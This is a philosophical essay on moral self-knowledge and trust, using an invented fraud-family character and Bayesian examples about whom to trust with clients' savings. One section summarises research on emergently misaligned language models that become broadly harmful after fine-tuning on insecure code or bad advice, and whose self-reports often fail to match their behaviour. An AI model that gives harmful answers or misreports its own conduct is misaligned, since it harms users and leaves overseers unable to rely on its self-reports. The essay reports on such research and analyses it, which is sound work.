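"Irrationally" here refers to the part of the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others that they can't justify. Suppose Ruth, the girl the schoolteacher adopted, rates her own honesty at nine out of ten and the average person's at six. If nearly everyone rates themselves at about nine, her own rating is a good guide to how other people would rate themselves, and she needs some reason to think that hers is more accurate than theirs. Ruth may still be as honest as she thinks, because her mistake may be that she rates everyone else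 too low. So the result doesn't show that people are worse than they believe. But a stranger can learn very little from Nell's good opinion of herself, since Ruth and most burglars have the same opinion of themselves.

Feeling morally superior isn't a reliable sign of bad conduct either. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes one study in which the feeling was unrelated to how people behaved in economic games, and another in which people behaved more morally after criticising someone had made them feel superior.

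A stranger might do better to ask people who know Nell. In "Agreement on the Perception of Moral Character" (Helzer and colleagues, 2014), students and other adults rated their own moral character, and their friends, relatives or acquaintances rated them on the same traits. The self-ratings agreed to some extent with the other people's ratings, and those raters also agreed with one another. This can happen even if almost everyone overrates themselves. If everybody adds two points to their own score, the scores are all too high, but the more honest people still tend to score higher than the less honest.

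Such agreement is less reassuring in Nell's case. Her cousins would sincerely call her honest and kind, partly because they have seen the same part of her life and learned the same opinion of the rest. The widower could tell a stranger something about her that they couldn't, but nobody would think of him as an acquaintance.

### Kant on hidden motives

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant says that experience can never establish with complete certainty that someone acted purely from duty. An honest person may examine herself as strictly as she can and find no motive except duty strong enough to explain a sacrifice she made. She still can't be sure that a hidden impulse of self-love wasn't the real cause, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have.

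Nell believes that she nursed her aunt out of love. But the whole family admired her for it, and the aunt owned the house, so she may have wanted admiration or an inheritance. She can remember feeling tender, but she may have felt that way whatever her motive was, so examining the memory more closely might not help. It might help to know whether she had also nursed an uncle who owned nothing and whom nobody liked. Kant denies only that such evidence could make her certain.

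In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant makes knowing one's own heart the first duty a person has to herself. He also holds that people can be wrong about whether something is a duty, but not about whether they have consulted their conscience. This fits Nell quite well, since at thirty she correctly believed that she had seriously asked herself whether she was good, but her answer was wrong.

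Kant would probably have been less willing than Rosen to call Nell morally ignorant. He thought ordinary people can tell right from wrong without philosophy, so he might well have suspected she knew fraud was wrong and had talked herself out of it. Kant mainly doubted the motives behind apparently good acts. That doubt matters less when someone is judging harmful acts, because the widower loses his savings whether Nell rang him out of greed or loyalty.

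### Language models trained on harmful material

Nobody can compare Nell's account of herself with everything she does. Researchers can come closer with a language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) and then compare its answers about itself with its answers on other subjects. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful material, such as code with security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated things, an effect called emergent misalignment.

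In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) had already found that models can describe behaviour they have learned only from examples. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code or to make risky choices could then state these tendencies.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether this extends to harmfulness in general. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then fine-tuned the resulting models again on correct answers or secure code, which gave them fifteen versions, counting the originals. They put 320 provocative prompts to each version ten times, used GPT-4.1 to score the answers, and kept the worst of each ten. They also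 asked each version to describe itself by choosing between words such as "harmless" and "harmful" or by rating itself on a scale.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and the versions trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71. The trivia versions rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average. Across all fifteen versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

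The models' self-assessments matched their conduct less closely after the second round of training, which used correct trivia answers. Average harmfulness fell by about two fifths, to 0.43, while self-assessed harmfulness fell by about three quarters, to 0.14. The sample was also small, with fifteen versions of three related models, and the self-assessment scores depended on the format of the question.

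Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a much larger mismatch. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on each of six harmful datasets. In 150 trials, they showed each version descriptions of a harmless AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it more closely resembled. They also asked each version 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer. They repeated the choice between descriptions with another model, Llama 3.1 70B.

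| Harmful training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries (Qwen) | Chose the harmful description (Qwen) | Chose the harmful description (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice (three versions) | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76–95% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

In another test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative from the original model, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code version chose its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent when it was harmful. People in the choice-blindness experiments made the opposite mistake and accepted answers they had never given.

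The mismatch in the table is probably less stark than it looks. Researchers asked which of the two descriptions fit the model's "typical behaviour", while the harmfulness figure counts a single bad answer in ten. A version that was usually harmless could have been right to choose the harmless description. The three versions that always chose it also scored between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment when they rated themselves directly, against 0.04 for the original model. In the GPT-4.1 experiments, the insecure-code versions averaged 0.36 on a similar measure. The two studies' results therefore agree fairly well where the questions were similar, and what a model's self-report seems to show depends partly on how researchers ask for it.

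Even a correct self-report may not come from self-observation. Weckauff and colleagues point out that training on harmful advice may lead a model to answer as a malicious assistant would, and a malicious assistant would call itself misaligned. An actor playing Iago can say in character that he is a villain without having examined himself. Some of Nell's self-report may be part of a role too, since she heard "we're decent people" at the kitchen table long before she could have checked whether it was true.

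It is contentious to say that a model "knows" it is harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues speak of self-awareness, though they accept that the models' self-descriptions may be a learned habit. Some AI safety researchers instead define knowledge by prediction. They call a system "unknowingly misaligned" if it is less confident than its human overseers about its future egregious behaviour and the goals behind it. This definition doesn't require any view about inner awareness, but the Qwen versions did not clearly show that they could predict their own behaviour. When asked how harmful their answers would be, all six gave scores that were too low for the harmful answers and too high for the harmless ones, though this may only mean that their guesses stayed near the middle of the scale.

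Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls for human oversight and correction partly because models may come out of training with flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". Weckauff and colleagues consider direct tests of behaviour more reliable than self-report. But a short test can also mislead, since every version they tested looked more harmful over ten tries than over one.

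## How to judge a newcomer with a bad upbringing

At thirty-two, Nell leaves home and applies for a job at a small office that pays bills and moves savings for old people who can't manage their own accounts. Joan, who runs the office, knows how Nell grew up. A week later Nell's cousin Tess, who grew up in the same household but is harmless, applies too. Both women sincerely say they are decent, and Joan can't tell which of them would rob her clients.

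### What trust adds to reliance

People rely on alarm clocks without trusting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone means accepting that she could let us down, and relying on her to be both able and willing to do what we want. Most philosophers think trust also involves some further ingredient, but they disagree about what it is. (Kelsall denies that trust is a kind of reliance at all.)

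Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that what trust adds to reliance is good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Richard Holton objects that a confidence trickster also relies on people's good will. For years Nell relied on customers being too kind to hang up, but she didn't trust them.

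Katherine Hawley explains trust by commitment rather than good will. She argues that we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. If Hawley's partner gets used to her cooking dinner every night but knows she never committed to it, he relies on her without trusting her to cook, and he has no reason to feel betrayed when she doesn't.

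Karen Jones later argued that a trustworthy person is competent and treats being counted on as a compelling reason to come through. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* defends a similar account and accepts that trustworthiness can serve bad ends as easily as good ones. Nell seems to have been trustworthy in this sense, since her family counted on her for years and she never let them down.

Few people dispute that a trustworthy person must be competent, and Jones counts moral skills as part of competence, such as knowing what it means to be honest or caring. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He is untrustworthy as a babysitter "however great his good will", because he has misunderstood what the parents left in his care.

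Unwitting corruption leaves a person feeling as much good will as ever but makes her worse at telling right from wrong. Nell would be fond of Joan, want the office to do well and chat warmly with the clients, but she might also see nothing wrong with moving a confused man's savings into whatever pays the office the best commission. Her good will towards clients may be weaker than she thinks, since the distress of strangers hardly moves her. Baier says the special risk in trusting people is harm we haven't noticed yet, or ill will they have disguised. Here, Nell and Joan might both fail to notice the harm.

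How much this matters depends on the job. Baier thinks that when we trust people with something, we usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it. Nell would need very little moral skill to put letters into envelopes, but a good deal to advise a widow who leaves the decision to her.

Joan can judge Nell differently for different purposes. D’Cruz (2020) suggests that distrust of someone's competence may be limited to a particular area. Joan could let Nell nurse a sick colleague and still keep her away from the savings.

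### A calculation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 per cent of newcomers from homes like Nell's are harmful, compared with 5 per cent of newcomers in general. Joan gives each one an honesty test, which harmless people pass 90 per cent of the time and knowing deceivers 30 per cent of the time. (This is a much better test than the research on lie detection would lead anyone to expect.)

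Of 1,000 newcomers from such homes, 700 are harmless, and 630 of those pass. If the other 300 are all knowing deceivers, 90 of them pass. So 90 of the 720 who pass are harmful, and passing lowers the chance that a newcomer is harmful from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of the 300 harmful newcomers sincerely think they are honest, and pass as often as harmless people do. Of these 240 people, 216 pass, along with 18 of the 60 deceivers. That makes 234 harmful people among the 864 who pass, or 27 per cent. The rate among all newcomers was 30 per cent, so Joan has learned almost nothing from the test.

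The general formula is

odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the person is harmful, divided by its probability if she is harmless. The odds that she is harmful are 0.3/0.7 before the test. If all the harmful newcomers are deceivers, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. If most are sincere, the probability that a harmful newcomer passes is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78, so the ratio is 0.78/0.9, or about 0.87. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

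Joan could look at conduct instead. Suppose each newcomer has ten chances to do harm when she thinks nobody will check, for example when a client loses count and hands over too much cash. Suppose also that harmless people decline 98 per cent of these chances, because even they make mistakes, and harmful people decline 70 per cent. If the chances are independent, the likelihood ratio for declining *n* of them is (0.70/0.98)ⁿ. For ten it is about 0.035, which lowers a 30 per cent risk that she is harmful to about 1.5 per cent.

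| Evidence, taken on its own | Homes like Nell's | Newcomers in general |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 5% |
| Passed the honesty test, if all harmful people are deceivers | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Passed the honesty test, if 80% of harmful people are sincere | 27% | 4.4% |
| Declined all ten unwatched chances | 1.5% | 0.2% |

How low the risk has to be depends on what the clients stand to gain or lose. Suppose that trusting a harmful newcomer costs them 50 times as much as they gain from trusting a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that she is harmful, trusting her pays on average when

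(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 50,

which means when *p* is below 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

By this standard, Joan shouldn't let even an ordinary newcomer handle savings on the first day, because 5 per cent is too high. An interview would be enough for an ordinary newcomer if harmful people always knew they were harmful, but not if most of them were sincere. If Joan relies on conduct alone, an ordinary newcomer falls below the threshold after three clean chances, and a newcomer from a home like Nell's falls below it after ten.

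### Where the calculation can fail

The formula for ten chances treats each one as an independent test, but a person may have decided about all of them in advance. Suppose a fifth of the harmful newcomers decline every small chance, perhaps because they are waiting for a big one, and the rest decline each one 62.5 per cent of the time. The average is still 70 per cent, but declining all ten now lowers the risk only from 30 to about 10 per cent. More small chances wouldn't lower it further, because nearly all the harmful people who have declined ten are the ones who never take them.

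The chances also have to involve whatever the upbringing distorted. Nell never cheats at cards or steals from colleagues. If colleagues would be the victims in all ten cases, she will decline as reliably as Tess, the likelihood ratio will be 1, and the risk will stay at 30 per cent. Joan learns something only from chances to exploit strangers who are unlikely to complain. Even then, Nell may not see the worst cases as temptations. She would hand back the extra cash but recommend the investment with the high commission with a clear conscience. So Joan has to check how the clients fared as well as whether any money is missing.

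The base rates (the shares of harmful people in each group before any test) are probably the weakest part. Nobody has counted the newcomers from homes like Nell's, and the Danish adoption figures, in which having convicted adoptive parents made little difference, suggest that a gap between 5 and 30 per cent may be far too wide. Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* says that people accept generalisations about things they fear even when those things are rare, and that reasoning from rigorous base rates would probably weaken the most harmful stereotypes. Joan's guess at a base rate doesn't have this advantage, because her fear may have affected it.

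The guess can also change her decision. Ten clean chances are enough only if the true figure is below about 37 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, they would leave the risk at about 5 per cent, which is too high.

Even a good count might not apply to Nell. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) points out that arguments for policies such as racial profiling depend on projecting past statistics into the future. People who left such homes twenty years ago may differ from those leaving now. It also isn't clear which group Nell belongs to. People who leave a family of fraudsters and look for honest work may be safer than those who stay, unless they chose this office to defraud the pensioners there.

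### Whether Joan may count the upbringing

If the invented figures were right, Joan would ask Tess for ten clean chances and a newcomer from an ordinary home for three, even though Tess has done nothing to deserve the extra seven.

The main argument for treating Nell differently is that Joan would otherwise make worse predictions. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) opens with a CIA handbook's warning to analysts against ignoring base rates. If Joan ignored them and trusted everyone after three clean chances, about 13.5 per cent of the newcomers she trusted from homes like Nell's would be harmful. The clients would lose money they could hardly earn again.

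Philosophers have mostly discussed the opposing case in connection with race. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Rima Basu imagines Spencer, a waiter who has read that black diners tip less on average than white diners. He believes that a black diner at one of his tables will tip badly, and insists that he is only following the evidence. Basu thinks he wrongs the diner by believing this, even if he gives her perfect service. Basu argues that people care what others believe about them, not only how others treat them.

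Basu asks readers to grant that Spencer seems to wrong the diner, so her argument won't do much to persuade someone who doesn't already feel that he does. Spencer's evidence is also weaker than he thinks, because a real difference between two averages can still be a poor basis for judging one person. Basu's later paper, *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), argues that how much evidence a person needs to justify a belief can depend on the moral stakes. On that view, statistics strong enough to justify a belief about the weather might not justify Spencer's belief about the diner.

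Renée Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, also thinks that what we may accept depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Her example is someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors. Jones probably is one, but Bolinger thinks that accepting it is a failure of reasoning as well as a moral problem, because the evidence isn't good enough given the harm a mistake could do. On this view, a 30 per cent risk that Tess is a thief seems far too low for Joan to accept that she is one, but too high for Joan to accept that she is safe.

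These arguments may not apply to the 30 per cent itself, since Joan doesn't believe that Tess is harmful, only that she might be. Enoch and Spectre make this point in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* with the example of a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled on him. His partner doesn't conclude that he is drinking again, but her confidence that he is rises from 10 to 80 per cent. This would hurt him in much the same way as if she fully believed it. Yet it is hard to see how morality could forbid her to become more confident after smelling the wine. Enoch and Spectre conclude that beliefs themselves don't wrong anyone, though people can wrong each other by failing to look for more evidence.

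Sarah Moss does apply moral rules to degrees of belief. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* she argues that degrees of belief can be knowledge, just as full beliefs can. She also thinks that we are often morally required to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics about her group, and that when we are, the statistics alone can't give us knowledge about her. Joan could reply that her figure already allows for exceptions, since it implies that seven in ten newcomers like Tess are harmless. Moss's best answer is probably that knowing there are exceptions is different from considering whether Tess is one, which would require Joan to find out something about Tess.

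High stakes don't always protect the person under suspicion. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalisations for which high stakes seem to make a belief *easier* to justify. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that moral considerations can bear on a belief in several directions at once, which leaves their overall effect unclear. Joan is in this position because she insults an honest woman if she wrongly suspects Tess, and a client may lose everything if she wrongly clears Nell. Even if she accepts that high stakes require more evidence, she can't tell from that alone which conclusion needs more.

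Upbringing also differs from race in a way that helps Joan. Being Salvadorean doesn't make a person sweep floors, but Nell's family taught her to defraud strangers, so her childhood could be a cause of what she does. That makes upbringing better evidence than race, but judging by it is no fairer to Tess, who had the same lessons and didn't choose them either.

Some generalisations may be unfair to use even if they are accurate. Erin Beeghly quotes an opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who said that an impermissible stereotype may have empirical support and so be in a sense "rational". O'Connor's example was the belief that mothers are closer to their children than fathers are. This may be true of most parents and still be a bad reason to give mothers and fathers different legal rights.

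Joan could avoid much of the problem by asking every newcomer for ten clean chances. Even people from homes like Nell's would then fall below the threshold, and Joan wouldn't have to ask anyone about their childhood. Ordinary newcomers would wait longer than their own risk requires, and the office would be short-handed in the meantime. But everyone would wait equally long, and Tess wouldn't be treated worse because of her relatives. This seems the best policy if Joan can accept the delay. If she can't, she should at least use the base rate only to decide how much more to find out about Tess, and then find it out.

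### If the judge is the corrupt one

Nell's father also had to judge a newcomer when Owen, an honest bookkeeper, married into the family. He had to decide whether Owen could safely see the accounts. By his standards, a harmful newcomer is one who might go to the police, and people raised by schoolteachers are a bad risk. He could have used Joan's method, giving Owen ten unwatched chances to telephone the fraud office and letting him do the books if he declined them all. The arithmetic would be correct, but the family would be selecting people it could rely on to take part in its crimes.

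The formulas work for any definition of harm, so what the judge measures depends on her values. Joan could have a milder version of the same problem. Perhaps she learned the trade from an employer who charged clients a fee they didn't understand, and she has charged it ever since. If Tess objects to the fee in her first week, Joan may count that as a sign of trouble, whereas Nell will think the fee is normal. Joan would then promote the wrong cousin because of her own upbringing.

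She can't rule this out by examining her conscience, for the same reasons that Nell couldn't. Her attitude to each newcomer can also affect what she notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trusting someone makes us resist evidence against that person, and that social stereotypes influence whom we distrust. Some philosophers recommend "humble trust", which involves being sceptical of one's own distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype. This would help Joan if she has grown up despising people from the harbour, but not if her mistake is about fees.

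Other people can check some of what Joan can't. Before she meets an applicant, she could write down what counts as harm in terms her clients would accept, such as money leaving an account without the client understanding where it went. The clients' children could see the files and complain to somebody other than Joan. An accountant who doesn't depend on her for work could look at the fees. She could also record her predictions about each newcomer and compare them with what happened, to see whether she is consistently too hard on people from certain homes.

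Baier proposes a more general test, which the encyclopedia quotes. A trust relationship fails the test if either side would no longer want to continue it after learning what the other is relying on. Nell's old customers would have hung up if they had known she was relying on their confusion. If Joan's clients would leave after learning how she sets her fee, something is wrong with the fee, however comfortable she feels about it. The test is useful because Joan can apply it without having good values, as long as she knows, or is willing to find out, what her clients would do.

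The test can fail when the victims have learned to accept the arrangement. Benson's imagined Greek slave, who accepts slavery, might have kept serving his owners even if he had known exactly what they relied on. Outside checks are also weaker when the outsiders share the judge's mistake. If a Southern planter in the 1850s had asked all his neighbours to audit his books, none of them would have listed the slaves as victims. He would have needed to hear from the slaves or from someone further away.

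### Refusing, trusting and going by steps

If Joan refuses everyone from homes like Nell's, she turns away 700 harmless people in every thousand to keep out 300 harmful ones. Tess loses the job and the chance to show what she is like, so the next employer will know no more about her than Joan did. If every employer refuses her, she could be honest for forty years and never have a record to show them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dishonouring people among the harms of misplaced distrust, and Tess would have good reason to feel dishonoured.

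For every thousand newcomers like Tess who were fully trusted from the first day, the clients would gain 700 units from the harmless ones and lose 15,000 to the rest. Full trust would suit Tess very well at first, but she might suffer from it later, because after one disaster Joan would probably stop hiring anyone with Tess's surname.

Joan could instead let each newcomer handle more as the evidence improves. Trusting someone brings a net gain on average when the possible loss divided by the gain is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With the same invented numbers, and assuming the chances are independent and of the right kind, a newcomer from a home like Nell's would progress as follows.

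| Clean chances so far | Probability that she is harmful | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 67 |

So Tess could start at once on work where she can do little damage, such as paying small bills up to a fixed limit. Later she could move larger sums with a second signature, and eventually on her own. Joan should be able to undo each step. A payment that the bank can recall for a month is a better test than one it can't, and insurance helps with payments that can't be recalled. Some decisions, such as investments, can do harm that takes years to appear, so Joan would have to keep them out of the early steps.

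Tess loses time and some wages this way, and bad luck could count against her. A harmless newcomer declines all ten chances only about 82 per cent of the time, so if Joan dismissed people for a single lapse, she would dismiss nearly one harmless newcomer in five. But she shouldn't ignore a lapse, because one in ten chances leaves the risk for someone from Tess's background at about 24 per cent. If Joan moves that person back to smaller sums and they decline nine more chances, their risk will fall below the threshold again.

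Tess may also say that Joan doesn't trust her, and at first she will be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether people can trust someone they monitor beyond a certain point. In the early weeks, Joan relies mostly on spending limits and second signatures. But she doesn't have to distrust Tess either, since philosophers generally agree that a person can neither trust nor distrust someone. Joan can truthfully tell her, "I don't let anyone move savings in their first month." Tess would find it much harder to hear that the rule was only for her.

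Joan should also tell newcomers that she will check some of their files, without saying which. They may then behave better than they would if they felt unobserved, so the evidence will be weaker. But an arrangement that depended on secret traps might collapse if Tess found out about them, and Baier observes that trust is much easier to maintain than to start.

Trusting people can sometimes make them more trustworthy. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, because they hope he will grow into the responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, says it may rest on only a little evidence. In an earlier version of *Notes to Trust*, McLeod (2015) mentions the worry that people will refuse to live up to such trust if they see it as a cunning way to manage them.

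Even if Nell responded well, therapeutic trust might not fix her problem. If Joan shows faith in her, Nell may become as loyal to Joan as she was to her father but still think of the clients as outsiders. She might then harm the clients even though the office was safe from her. She also needs someone to go through the files with her and explain why a widow who says "whatever you think best, dear" hasn't agreed to a high commission. If Nell has to telephone the widow six months later and ask how she is managing, Nell may learn how the widow has fared, which is the kind of thing her family took care to hide from her.

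Giving access in steps works better against sincere wrongdoers than against patient liars. A liar who knows what Joan is looking for can behave perfectly until she has access to the large accounts, so an honesty test may be more useful against her. Nell would pass the honesty test, but she has no reason to hide conduct she thinks is normal. If she is still disposed to overcharge confused people, she will probably do it in her first month, with small sums, and record it in the file.
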